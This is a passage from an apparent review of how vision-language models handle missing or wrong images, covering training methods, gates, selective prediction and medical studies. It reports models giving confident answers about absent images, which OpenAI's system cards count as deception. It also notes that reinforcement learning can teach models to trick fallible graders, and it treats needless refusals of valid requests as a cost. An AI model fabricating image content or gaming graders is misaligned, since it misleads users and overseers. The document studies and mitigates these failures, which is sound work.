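Stage 1 seems to contribute little, at least for this model. On the development questions, Stage 2 alone had a mirage rate of 6.1% and refused 22.2% of valid requests, while both stages together had a mirage rate of 6.0% and refused 29.2%. The two runs apparently used the same seed. Stage 1 alone raised the mirage rate on the held-out test from 45.0% to 72.6%.

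The larger comparison of ten models did not test Stage 2 alone, so Stage 1 may be more useful in other architectures. The order of the stages also matters for some of them. Running Stage 2 first left the Qwen2.5-VL-7B seeds with mirage rates above 50%, but it beat the standard order in five of the 15 configurations. Stage 2 alone seems the sensible starting point for a developer with limited time.

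### Other questions and other kinds of input

Judge error is unlikely to explain a fall this large. The judge that reads captions overestimates mirages compared with human labels, but both ranked the five configurations that people checked in the same order. The judge gave the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses when it was given the images instead, so the captions themselves caused few errors. The remaining rate on in-domain wrong images is less certain, because people often disagreed about those cases.

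The researchers also tested whether the training carries over to domains it did not cover. They retrained the Stage 2 adapters ten times, leaving out a different domain each time, and repeated this with three seeds. The average mirage rate on the omitted domain was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% the full method reached after training on every domain.

They then tested on MMStar, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, and produced the invalid inputs in a different way. Without further training, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and its accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 56.3% for the unmodified model. Stage 2 alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.3%. The MMStar results are stronger evidence than those from the main test, because the main test's questions come from the same collections as the training data and its invalid inputs were made by the same procedure.

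TIDE did not reduce errors on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions in images the model does receive. The trained model scored 56.7% and the unmodified one 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error. This fits the distinction between mirages and hallucinations, since training a model to refuse when it has the wrong image doesn't teach it to read the right one.

Blurring valid images raised the refusal rate of the model trained with both stages from 29.2% to 63.0%. Refusing is right if the blur hides the answer, but an application that receives phone photographs might refuse many that are still readable.

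None of these tests covers an absent image. The formulas use ∅ for one, but the experiments use a black picture instead. A model trained on all four kinds of input might or might not decline when no image arrives. The ablations give some reason to doubt that it would, because a model trained without black images had a mirage rate of 21.8% on them, even though it had learned to refuse wrong images. If the model did decline, it might wrongly tell the user that the image was blank.

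A developer could add a fifth version of each question with no image and a target such as "No image is attached. Please upload it." The training data would also need text questions that don't need an image, paired with normal answers, or the model might learn to ask for an image whenever it has none.

### Training compared with gates

An external gate can match TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight published detectors as gates in front of the unmodified model. The table compares the two best detectors with one seed of TIDE on the development questions. The probe is modelled on HALP.

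| Method | Mirage rate | Valid questions refused | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| HALP-style probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

TIDE kept more correct answers than either gate. It beat the probe by 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 10.0), so the true advantage could be small. The researchers explain the lead by noting that training can improve answers, while a gate can only discard them. Part of the advantage therefore comes from practice on benchmark answers, which the gated model never had. A fairer comparison would put the gate in front of a model fine-tuned on valid examples, although that model would produce a mirage on nearly every invalid input the gate missed.

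The loss in accuracy also depends on the judge. In the table, TIDE scored almost ten points lower than the unmodified model. On the held-out test, which used a different judge, the same seed scored only 1.3 points lower.

Gates do worse with models that produce more mirages without a gate, because a gate cannot change how the model responds to the inputs the gate lets through. If a gate let through 10% of invalid inputs, and the models responded to those as they do to other invalid inputs, the final mirage rate would be about 4.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.8% for Idefics3-8B, the model with the highest rate in the study. Ahmed and colleagues put the SigLIP gate in front of each unmodified model and matched its false-abstention rate to TIDE's. Of the 13 configurations they could compare, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in nine and the gate had the lower rate in one. Neither was clearly lower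 in the other three.

A gate remains the practical choice for a model that is closed or that the developer cannot retrain. A developer who can train the model may still want to add a gate, but using both would produce more false abstentions than either method alone, since their errors would only partly overlap.

### OpenAI's rewards for admitting a missing input

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training with missing images. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI acknowledges that this can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, because attempts that appear successful earn high rewards.

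To counter this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were programming tasks that needed an unavailable network or hardware. In others, a tool such as the web browser was disabled or returned errors. In a third group, OpenAI removed important content from the user's request to imitate cases such as a question about a missing image.

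OpenAI then tested GPT-5 on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave confident answers about the missing images 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

The size of the drop suggests that the training worked, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks. The test also closely resembles one of the training scenarios. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which contains a wider range of underspecified, badly posed and unanswerable questions. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, up from 44% for o3.

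Every question in the modified CharXiv test lacks its image, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5 does not refuse everything, since it scored 84.2% on MMMU, an ordinary benchmark with images. But neither score measures how often it refuses questions that come with a valid image, and such refusals were TIDE's main drawback.

### The setback in GPT-5.2

The problem returned four months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports CharXiv results separately for prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer, and prompts with lenient ones. It also reports the rate of deception that OpenAI's monitors found in samples of ChatGPT traffic.

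| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output | 34.1% | 54% |
| ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 prioritized the output format when it conflicted with declining. For example, a prompt that accepts only an integer leaves no permitted way to report a missing chart. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to this conflict. The conflict cannot explain all of it, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points with lenient prompts. A strict format also does not force a model to invent an answer, since GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate with both kinds of prompt.

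TIDE's results suggest that training can make models keep declining under such instructions. Demanding direct answers barely raised the trained Qwen model's mirage rate, possibly because its training mixed refusals with very short answers.

OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5 is the share of responses classified as deceptive, whereas the later test measured whether the model attempted an answer. A model can attempt an answer without meeting the definition of deception, so the figures do not show that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 is safer because both figures come from the same test.

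The traffic figures fell while the missing-image figures rose. These results are consistent if missing images are rare among ChatGPT requests, because a large change in rare cases hardly affects the average. For the same reason, averages from ordinary traffic can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

Two later cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), estimate deceptive behaviour from prompts that represent normal ChatGPT use. OpenAI found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, though it suspects that some were false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations. It also reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context in health conversations when information might be missing. That test did not involve images, but the result is another sign that a new version can be less cautious than its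 predecessor. Developers who rely on a model to report missing images should repeat their own test, with their application's output format, at every model update.

### Why GPT-5 looks better on CharXiv than on Phantom-0

OpenAI's 9% figure for GPT-5 seems to conflict with Phantom-0, where the frontier models, including GPT-5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

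Subject matter is probably one of them. CharXiv questions concern the labels, values and trends in a particular chart, which are hard to guess from the text. Phantom-0 also includes medical scans and tissue slides, for which a plausible answer is easier to produce. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested likewise flagged a missing image far more often in questions about documents than about microscopy, though question format may explain that difference.

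The scoring also differs. Phantom-0 counted every response that neither acknowledged the missing image nor hedged. OpenAI's classifier flagged deception, defined by OpenAI as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. If the model's reasoning also treated the missing chart as present, its answer might not count as deception, even though it would be a mirage.

The model version may also matter, because OpenAI's 9% applies to GPT-5 with extended reasoning and Phantom-0 may have used different settings. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions and score all the answers with both judges.

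## Choosing whether to answer, ask for the image or hand over to a person

Most methods for preventing mirages also refuse some valid requests, so a developer must decide how many needless refusals to accept. When the system doesn't answer, the developer must also choose whether it simply refuses, asks the user for an image or passes the request to a person.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction is a framework for models that can decline to answer. It is older than VLMs, and Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, introduced it to questions about images. Their system has two parts. A model f produces an answer to the input x, and a selector g decides whether to release it:

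h(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and no answer if g(x) = 0

The simplest method is to have the system answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

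Keeping a model's error rate low can mean letting it answer very few questions. The best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were right more than 70% of the time when they answered every question. When the models' own confidence determined which questions they answered, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of them while keeping the error rate on those answers to 1%. In one case, a trained selector that uses the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer raised the share of questions answered from 6.8% to 15.6%.

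### The cost rule

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is. A system should answer only if

probability of error × cost of an error < cost of not answering

Whitehead and colleagues build these costs into a score called Effective Reliability. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer earns 0. Compared with a fully correct answer, declining costs 1 point and an error costs 1 + c. If p is the probability of error, the rule becomes

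p × (1 + c) < 1

With c = 1, the system should answer if the probability of error is below 50%. The limit falls to 9.1% with c = 10 and to 1.0% with c = 100. An application that identifies paintings for tourists might use c = 1, and one that reads X-rays might need c = 100 or more.

### Why confidence is not evidence

The cost rule can allow a mirage. In the earlier pneumothorax example, a model answers "no" without an X-ray and is right for the 95% of patients who have no collapsed lung. With c = 10, the rule gives 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, so the system releases the answer, even though answering "no" every time would miss every collapsed lung.

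Raising the penalty for an error does not solve this. With c = 100, the rule would block the answer about the collapsed lung but still let the system answer "no" for any condition that affects fewer than about 1% of patients.

A system therefore needs to confirm that the right image arrived and supports the question before it considers how confident it is in an answer. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish TIDE from selective prediction in the same way, saying that TIDE should decline an unsupported question even if a guess would probably be right.

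Confidence can also become less reliable when the image is missing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a detailed written description. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.09 to 0.25, mainly because the model's confidence stayed high while it made more mistakes.

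When the researchers then replaced each description with a picture generated from it, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and the calibration error fell to 0.15. Since the pictures came from the same descriptions, this suggests that lost information explains only part of the overconfidence. LLaVA-1.5 is an old and fairly small model, but the researchers saw similar overconfidence in a Qwen model. A confidence threshold set on questions with images may therefore not work for questions without them.

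### How the base rate changes the trade-off

Suppose an application receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 contain a black image and the rest are valid. At the rates Ahmed and colleagues measured, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B would produce mirages for about 74 of the black images, and the version they trained to decline would produce them for fewer than one. But the trained version would also raise the number of false abstentions from about 257 to 1,465.

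Training would therefore cause about 16 extra refusals for every mirage it prevented. It is worthwhile if a mirage does more than 16 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which seems likely for a medical report but doubtful for a holiday photograph.

This ratio depends heavily on how common invalid images are and what kind they are. The table shows how many extra refusals it takes to prevent one mirage if all the invalid images are of one kind.

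| Kind of invalid image | 0.1% of requests invalid | 1% invalid | 10% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 166 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Out-of-domain wrong image | 603 | 60 | 5.4 |
| In-domain wrong image | 930 | 92 | 8.4 |

Few developers will know these shares in advance. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* reports that in several studies of remote skin care, about 10% to 40% of patients' photographs were of low quality. Blank and missing images may be much rarer. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* describes a programme in which people treated for skin cancer photographed their own skin. Of 189 initial submissions, 118 had some blurring and only one contained no image. Developers should therefore count each kind of failure separately, because a high rate of blurred photographs does not justify a strict refusal rule for blank ones.

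### The order of the checks

A low-compute check that runs before the model can change these figures more than training does. The pixel gate from *Detect Before You Leap* caught every black image in its test and refused 0.84% of valid requests. The table adds the gate to the example with 100 black images, assuming that the gate and the model make mistakes independently.

| System | Mirages on black images | Valid requests refused |
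|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74 | 257 |
| Trained model | Fewer than 1 | 1,465 |
| Pixel gate, then unmodified model | 0 | About 339 |
| Pixel gate, then trained model | 0 | About 1,536 |

If black images were the only problem, the gate with the unmodified model would clearly be the best choice. But the gate lets wrong images through, and training helps with those.

When a request must pass every check, the order of the checks does not affect which answers the system releases, but it does affect what happens to requests that fail. If a system sent low-confidence answers to a radiologist before checking the pixels, the radiologist would receive some black frames and could do nothing with them. With the pixel check first, the system would ask the user to send the X-ray again.

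The order of the checks does affect which answers are released if passing one check lets a request skip another. For example, a developer might save time by checking the image only when the model's confidence is below 90%. The "no pneumothorax" answer, at 95% confidence, would then reach the user without an image check.

Methods that look for more evidence before declining also need to check first that an image is present. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, ReCoVERR, for recovering some of the many correct answers that a strict risk limit discards. With a limit of 10%, one model answered fewer than 4% of the questions in a benchmark and withheld 94% of its correct answers. ReCoVERR prompts the VLM with simpler questions about the same image. If the VLM has low confidence that a floor has two colours of tile but high confidence that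 the tiles are red and white, the system releases the answer "two".

ReCoVERR raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5 from 25.1% to 45.4% in this benchmark, but its risk was 11.3%. It exceeded the 10% risk limit in all five combinations of model and confidence measure, and met a 20% limit in four of them. The method would not help with a missing image, because a model that invents an X-ray could also invent answers to the simpler questions, and these could appear to confirm the original finding.

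### Five ways to respond

Once a check fails, the best response depends on what someone could do about it.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to send the image again | It is absent, blank, damaged or the wrong one, and the user has the right one | The user may not reply |
| Ask for another view | The right subject is visible but a necessary detail is not | The user needs good directions |
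| Answer from the text, with a label | The question has a useful general answer | The user may overlook the label |
| Escalate to a person | The records conflict, a resend failed or an error would be serious | It takes time and skilled staff |
| Refuse | Nobody can obtain the missing evidence | The user gets no help |

**Asking again.** A request costs the user some effort and works only if it brings a usable image. Let a be the cost of the request, r the chance that it succeeds, N the cost of leaving the question unanswered and L the expected cost of errors in an answer based on the new image. Asking is better than refusing if

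a < r × (N − L)

With the invented values a = 1, N = 10 and L = 2, a request is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. In the ASICA programme, patients sent further photographs after 48 of 109 requests (44%). The rate was 59% at one site and 28% at the other. With these values, a request would be worthwhile at either site if most of the new photographs were usable. But more than half of the requests brought no new photographs, so a medical application also needs a deadline after which someone follows up.

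**Escalating.** Asking for the image again will not fix a false abstention, because the user will probably send the same valid image and get the same refusal. If the second copy passes the mechanical checks, the system should hand the request to a person instead of asking again. Ahmed and colleagues intend their trained model to trigger abstention or human review. Escalating every refusal would take a lot of staff time, though. In the example with 10,000 requests, their model would refer about 1,565, of which 94% would be valid. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 52 hours.

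**Answering from the text.** A VLM may not be the best model for answering from text alone. On multiple-choice exam questions without images, Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 39.8%, while Vicuna, the language model it is based on, scored 53.9%. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Models given both text and images did best, models trained only on text came next, and models trained on both but given only text did worst. Most of these models were small classifiers, so the result may not hold for frontier VLMs.

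An application could send questions that arrive without an image to a separate text model. Kim and colleagues object that this requires maintaining two models and reliably detecting when an image is missing. The application can detect a missing image by counting attachments, but a developer still has to decide whether the question needs one. The application should label the answer as general information that is not based on an image.

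### A useful request for an image

The system should say what arrived, what is missing and what it can still offer, because "I cannot answer" leaves the user to guess what went wrong. For the wrist question with no attachment, it could reply: "I received your question but no image. Please attach the front and side X-rays of the left wrist. I can explain how doctors look for a fracture, but I can't tell whether this wrist has one."

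Stating what arrived also helps the user catch mistakes, including the system's. If the reply describes the attachment as a photograph of a receipt, a user who sent a receipt by accident will understand at once, and a user who can see that they attached an X-ray will know that the refusal is wrong. Facts such as the number of files should come from the software, since the model could invent those too.

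*VIAssist* (2024) adapts a model for people with visual impairments. In one example, where a sign is only partly visible, the reply states that only the letters "n Door" are in the picture and explains how to retake the photograph without cutting off the rest.

### Whether models ask when they should

Letting models ask questions has mixed results. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 654 instructions that did not fit their images. Some instructions referred to an absent object, and others were ambiguous, relied on contradictory information or were impossible to carry out. The researchers first gave the instructions alone, then allowed one clarifying question, and finally required one. A reply succeeded if it pointed out the problem or asked a relevant question about it.

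| Model | Success with the instruction alone | Asked when allowed | Success when allowed to ask | Success when required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 13.8% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 52.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 91.1% | 80.3% | 66.9% |

OpenAI's o3 rarely asked questions unprompted, but 98.9% of those it did ask were relevant. When asked directly whether such a problem existed, it answered with 83.5% accuracy. The main obstacle therefore seems to be deciding to raise the problem. GPT-4o showed a similar gap when prompted to reason step by step. It identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%.

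Yan and colleagues recommend requiring a question, but this test cannot show whether that would be worthwhile in practice. Every instruction was flawed, so no question could be needless. In the earlier example, an application that always asked a question would ask 9,900 users with valid images for clarification. InternVL2.5-8B also did worse when it had to ask than when it could choose. The high scores measure whether the question was relevant, and the researchers did not check whether a user's reply led to a correct result.

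*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pictures with hidden, blurred or incomplete subjects. A model could name the subject, decline or ask for a change, such as a different camera angle. If it asked for a change, it received a new picture and could try again. In one group of tests, blocks hid the object and the model could ask the user to move them. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all scored 0% on these tests.

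GPT-5.2 averaged 24.8% across all seven kinds of test, but only 13.3% on six of them. It scored 93.6% on the seventh, a well-known dataset that the researchers suspect was in its training data. Larger models did not reliably ask more often, and hints in the prompt increased requests but improved accuracy only slightly. Some models asked more often because they were less likely to decline, and they understood the picture no better. Further training that rewarded useful requests helped, even on kinds of test left out of that training.

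The researchers had removed most pictures that models could identify immediately, so these results also provide little evidence about needless requests. To measure them, a developer would need a test that mixes sufficient and insufficient images in realistic proportions.

### Guiding people to retake a photograph

Asking for another view helps only if the user knows how to take it. This matters most for blind people, who cannot check the framing themselves. *Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built from photographs and questions submitted by visually impaired people. A model had to decide whether the picture should be left unchanged, whether the camera should move left, right, up or down, or whether moving it would not help.

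GPT-4o chose correctly in 60% of the 821 cases. But when the camera needed to move, the model gave the right direction only 19% of the time and often gave the opposite one. Always choosing "left" would have been right in 38.5% of those cases.

The researchers created training examples by cropping pictures that a model had understood. If removing the left side made the model's answer wrong, the correct direction was "left". After this training, the best models gave the right direction in 43% to 52% of cases that needed one, depending on the settings. That is an improvement, but a blind user would still get a wrong or missing direction about half the time. Real photographs may also need several corrections at once, such as moving up and stepping back, which the test did not allow.

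Blind and low-vision participants in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) wanted guidance on lighting before taking a photograph, on camera angle while taking it, and on any remaining problems afterwards. The paper also warns that people with multiple disabilities may find such guidance harder to follow. It argues that developers should first make models better at reading poor photographs and avoid putting the work of taking better ones on disabled users. A false abstention adds to that work by making someone retake a photograph that was already good enough.

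Some assistants let the model decide. A system prompt in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) allows the model to ask for more details or a picture from another angle if it can't solve the problem at first. o3 rarely used such permission, so a developer should measure how often the model asks.

Medical researchers have tried checking photographs before patients send them. In *Wound Image Quality From a Mobile Health Tool*, a randomized feasibility study, patients who received immediate feedback took better pictures of their wounds than those who used the same application without it. *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* introduces ImageQX, which shows patients why a skin photograph is poor and, at 15 megabytes, is small enough to run inside a phone application. It would have stopped 1,819 pictures that were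 poor or showed no skin from reaching dermatologists during the study, but its effect on patients in actual use is still untested.

### Filling in the missing image

An application can also estimate what the missing input would have contributed. The Latent Imagination Module by Kim and colleagues does this without generating a picture. It starts with one learned vector for each patch token that the VLM normally takes as input. Several layers of cross-attention add information from the question to these vectors, which the VLM then receives in place of an encoded image.

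Training leaves the VLM unchanged and adjusts only the module, using 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions without images. It uses the ordinary loss for the correct answer:

−log p(a | q, z(q))

Here z(q) stands for the vectors the module produces from question q. The loss does not require them to resemble a real image. Kim and colleagues reason that one text can fit many pictures, so training the vectors to match real images would produce a blurred average.

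They tested the module with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,017 ScienceQA questions that normally come with images.

| Input | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 54.5% | 0.305 |
| Text only | 48.6% | 0.377 |
| Text and the module's vectors | 56.8% | 0.094 |

Results were slightly better with the module than with the real images, but the module cannot have recovered what the images showed, because its vectors depend only on the text. The same question would produce identical vectors whichever picture was missing. The gain must come from better use of the text, and practice on multiple-choice questions may account for part of it. Random vectors and blank pictures did not produce the same improvement. This shows that the content of the vectors matters, but it does not show that they represent an image.

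Temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the model's scores by a single fitted number, achieves much of the same improvement in calibration. On the exam questions, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.095, compared with 0.037 for the module. Temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged, however, and the module raised it from 39.8% to 62.2%.

Filling in the missing input suits tasks whose goal is a prediction. For example, a film website could use it to estimate a film's genre when the poster is missing. The estimate describes the film, so nobody would mistake it for a description of the poster. The website can also measure how accurate such estimates are on films with known genres. If an estimate is too uncertain under the cost rule, the website can ask for the poster.

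The same method would be harmful for the question "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" The answer would be a mirage by design, and its better-calibrated confidence could help it pass a confidence threshold. A hospital could reasonably predict the chance of a fracture from a patient's age, injury and symptoms if it presented the result as a risk estimate. But it could not reasonably put that estimate in a radiology report, where a reader would take it as a finding from the X-ray.

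## Evidence from medicine and other high-stakes uses

Most of the evidence on models that decline comes from medicine, but its strength varies greatly. Benchmarks test a model with questions about public images. Retrospective studies run a model on the records of real patients whose care has already ended. Studies in clinics can show what happens to patients and staff when a system rejects an image. Nearly all the evidence on VLMs comes from benchmarks, and the best evidence from clinics is about an older kind of system that screens photographs of the retina.

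### Where detectors fail on radiology benchmarks

On the chest X-ray questions in ReXVQA, TC-LIA, the CLIP-based score that Miah and colleagues developed, was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's (AUROC 0.497). A threshold strict enough to reject 90% of the wrong X-rays would also reject about 90% of the right ones. The score was also weak on pathology images (0.566 on PathVQA) and on a second radiology set (0.626). When the wrong image came from another domain, the AUROC was at least 0.751 in all ten domains.

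The full ensemble adds the VLM's own classification and a trained classifier, but it still depends on training data that includes similar images. When Miah and colleagues left ReXVQA out of the training data, the mirage rate there was 24.4% of all records. The pixel gate catches the blank images, which make up a quarter of the records, so the mirages must come from the half with wrong images. The ensemble therefore accepted about 49% of the wrong images (24.4 ÷ 50).

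Most of those were probably other patients' X-rays, since the ensemble is much better at rejecting out-of-domain images. Its accuracy of 73.4% is close to what a system would get by refusing everything, but nearly all of its errors were mirages, in which it answered when it should have refused. It therefore refused at most about 9% of valid requests.

A hospital could get a similar result if it bought such a detector for a type of scan missing from the detector's training data. The training set contained only 100 questions per domain, each with four kinds of input, so a hospital could feasibly collect local examples. It would still need to test the detector on swapped scans from the same department, because an average score across receipts, photographs and X-rays hides this failure.

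Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Withholding unstable answers can make radiology answers more accurate, but the method hardly helps when the image is wrong. Miah and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B across their benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. Checking whether answers agreed across rewordings of the question gave 0.550.

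An answer that passes the ensemble can still be wrong. One question asked about a medium-density structure near the front wall of the abdomen. Given the correct CT scan, GPT-5.4 reported a crescent of low-density free air, which often means a perforated bowel, and the ensemble released the reply. The structure in the question was denser than air, so GPT-5.4 may have described the wrong thing.

### What remains after training

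TIDE, the method for training models to decline, was also weakest on radiographs. When Ahmed and colleagues left one domain out of training at a time, mirages on that domain fell below the original level in all 30 combinations of domain and seed, and the drop was clear in 29. The highest remaining rates were on the two sets of chest radiographs, one of which was ReXVQA.

It is unclear how to reduce these remaining mirages. Across 13 configurations, Ahmed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.36) between clearer separation of right and wrong images in a model's projector and fewer mirages, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Training for 1,600 steps instead of 800 didn't help either. The mirage rate on in-domain wrong images was 29.0% under the judge that reads only the response, and they describe this as a return of the problem.

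Both research groups warn against using their method as a standalone clinical decision system.

### Why another patient's X-ray is hard to reject

The difficulty comes partly from the task and not only from the detectors. Suppose a detector receives a question q and an image v. If the image is right, it comes from the images that normally accompany that question. If it is an in-domain wrong image, it comes at random from the whole domain. The best score any detector can compute from these two inputs is the ratio

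r = p(v | q) ÷ p(v)

The top line is the probability of the image given the question, and the bottom line is its probability in the domain as a whole.

If 5% of chest X-rays show a pacemaker, and the question "Where does the pacemaker lead end?" is asked only about those X-rays, then r is 20 for an X-ray with a pacemaker and 0 for one without. A perfect detector would reject 95% of random swaps without refusing any valid requests.

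A doctor can ask "Is there a pneumothorax?" about any chest X-ray. If the question makes no X-ray more likely than another, r is 1 for all of them and the best possible AUROC is 0.5. A larger encoder or more training would not change that, because the question doesn't distinguish one patient from another.

An AUROC of 0.497 therefore doesn't show how much of the failure a better detector could fix. Many ReXVQA questions list four possible findings, and a skilled reader could reject an X-ray that shows none of them. Testing radiologists on the same correct and swapped X-rays would show how well the task can be done, but no such test seems to exist.

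A patient's age, a known implant or an earlier X-ray could help detect a swapped image when the question alone isn't enough. Checking the patient identifier and order number is simpler and more reliable.

### Predictions from emergency department records

*ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) moved from benchmark questions to records of past emergency visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model had to predict, 90 minutes after a patient's arrival, whether the patient would enter intensive care, using the written record and an image of the patient's ECG. In a second task, it had to predict six kinds of deterioration within 24 hours, including cardiac arrest and the need for mechanical ventilation. Each test set had about 6,000 visits.

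Liang and colleagues kept the written record fixed and gave the model the patient's own ECG, one from another patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. A model that benefits from the right ECG should do best with the patient's own. They call the failure ECG neglect if the patient's own ECG is no better than either alternative, and ECG confusion if having an ECG helps but another patient's works just as well.

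None of the four unmodified VLMs predicted intensive care better with the patient's own ECG than with someone else's. Qwen3.5-4B had a balanced accuracy of 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. MedGemma1.5-4B did better with an ECG than without, but no better with the right one than with the wrong one. When predicting deterioration, the two Qwen models scored highest with the right ECG, while Gemma4-4B scored lowest with it.

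The Qwen3.5-4B result is weaker evidence that the model neglects the ECG than it looks. Whatever input it was given, the model predicted admission barely better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that can't do the task won't do much better with the right ECG, even if it reads the trace.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B in two main ways. One was LoRA, the low-rank adapter method that TIDE also uses. The other was visual prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and places four learned vectors before the image tokens. A mask stops the text tokens from attending to these vectors directly, so the vectors can affect the answer only through the image tokens.

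Visual prompt tuning first trains the vectors to predict the outcome from the right ECG. It then trains them to increase the margin

m = log p(y | x, own ECG) − log p(y | x, other ECG)

where x is the written record and y the correct outcome. The margin can grow because the model improves with the right ECG or because it gets worse with the wrong one. Raising the probability of the correct outcome from 40% to 80% with the right ECG has the same effect on m as lowering it from 50% to 25% with the wrong one. A smaller term in the loss keeps rewarding correct predictions from the right ECG.

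The table shows balanced accuracy after training.

| Task and method | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Intensive care, visual prompt tuning | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Deterioration, LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Deterioration, visual prompt tuning | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

Visual prompt tuning made the model depend on the right ECG. It scored about 16.5 points higher with the right ECG than with the wrong one for intensive care, and about 5.5 points higher for deterioration. The second stage of training was essential to this. Without it, the model scored 63.4% on deterioration with the right ECG and 63.7% with the wrong one. Adding it raised the score with the right ECG by 4.1 points and lowered the score with the wrong one by 1.6, so most of the new gap came from better predictions with the right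 ECG.

The comparison with no ECG is less informative. The learned vectors act only through image tokens, so they can have almost no effect when there is no image, and the design alone would produce a low score in that column.

For intensive care, LoRA made better predictions without any ECG (74.7%) than visual prompt tuning did with the right one (70.6%). If the written record already contains most of the useful information, ignoring the ECG reduces accuracy only slightly, as Proposition 1 would suggest. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA predicts better and leave it to future work to combine its accuracy with real use of the ECG.

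The more a model relies on the image, the more harmful a mix-up becomes. Swapping the ECG lowered the LoRA model's score on intensive care by less than one point, but lowered the visual prompt model's by 16.5. The larger drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mix-up, because the researchers always chose an ECG from a patient with a different outcome. Even so, a hospital that trains a model to use its images better has more need to check that the model received the right one.

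The study tests whether models rely on the ECG, but not whether they can abstain. The models had to predict an outcome in every condition, and the study did not measure whether any of them could report a missing or mismatched ECG. The results for the trained model come from one model and one hospital, and the error bars reflect the choice of test visits, not differences between training runs.

### What rejection costs in retinal screening

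Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to detect this damage without a specialist reading the photographs of the retina. It is a narrow classifier and much older than current VLMs, but unlike them, it has a check that stops it from giving a result when the photographs are inadequate.

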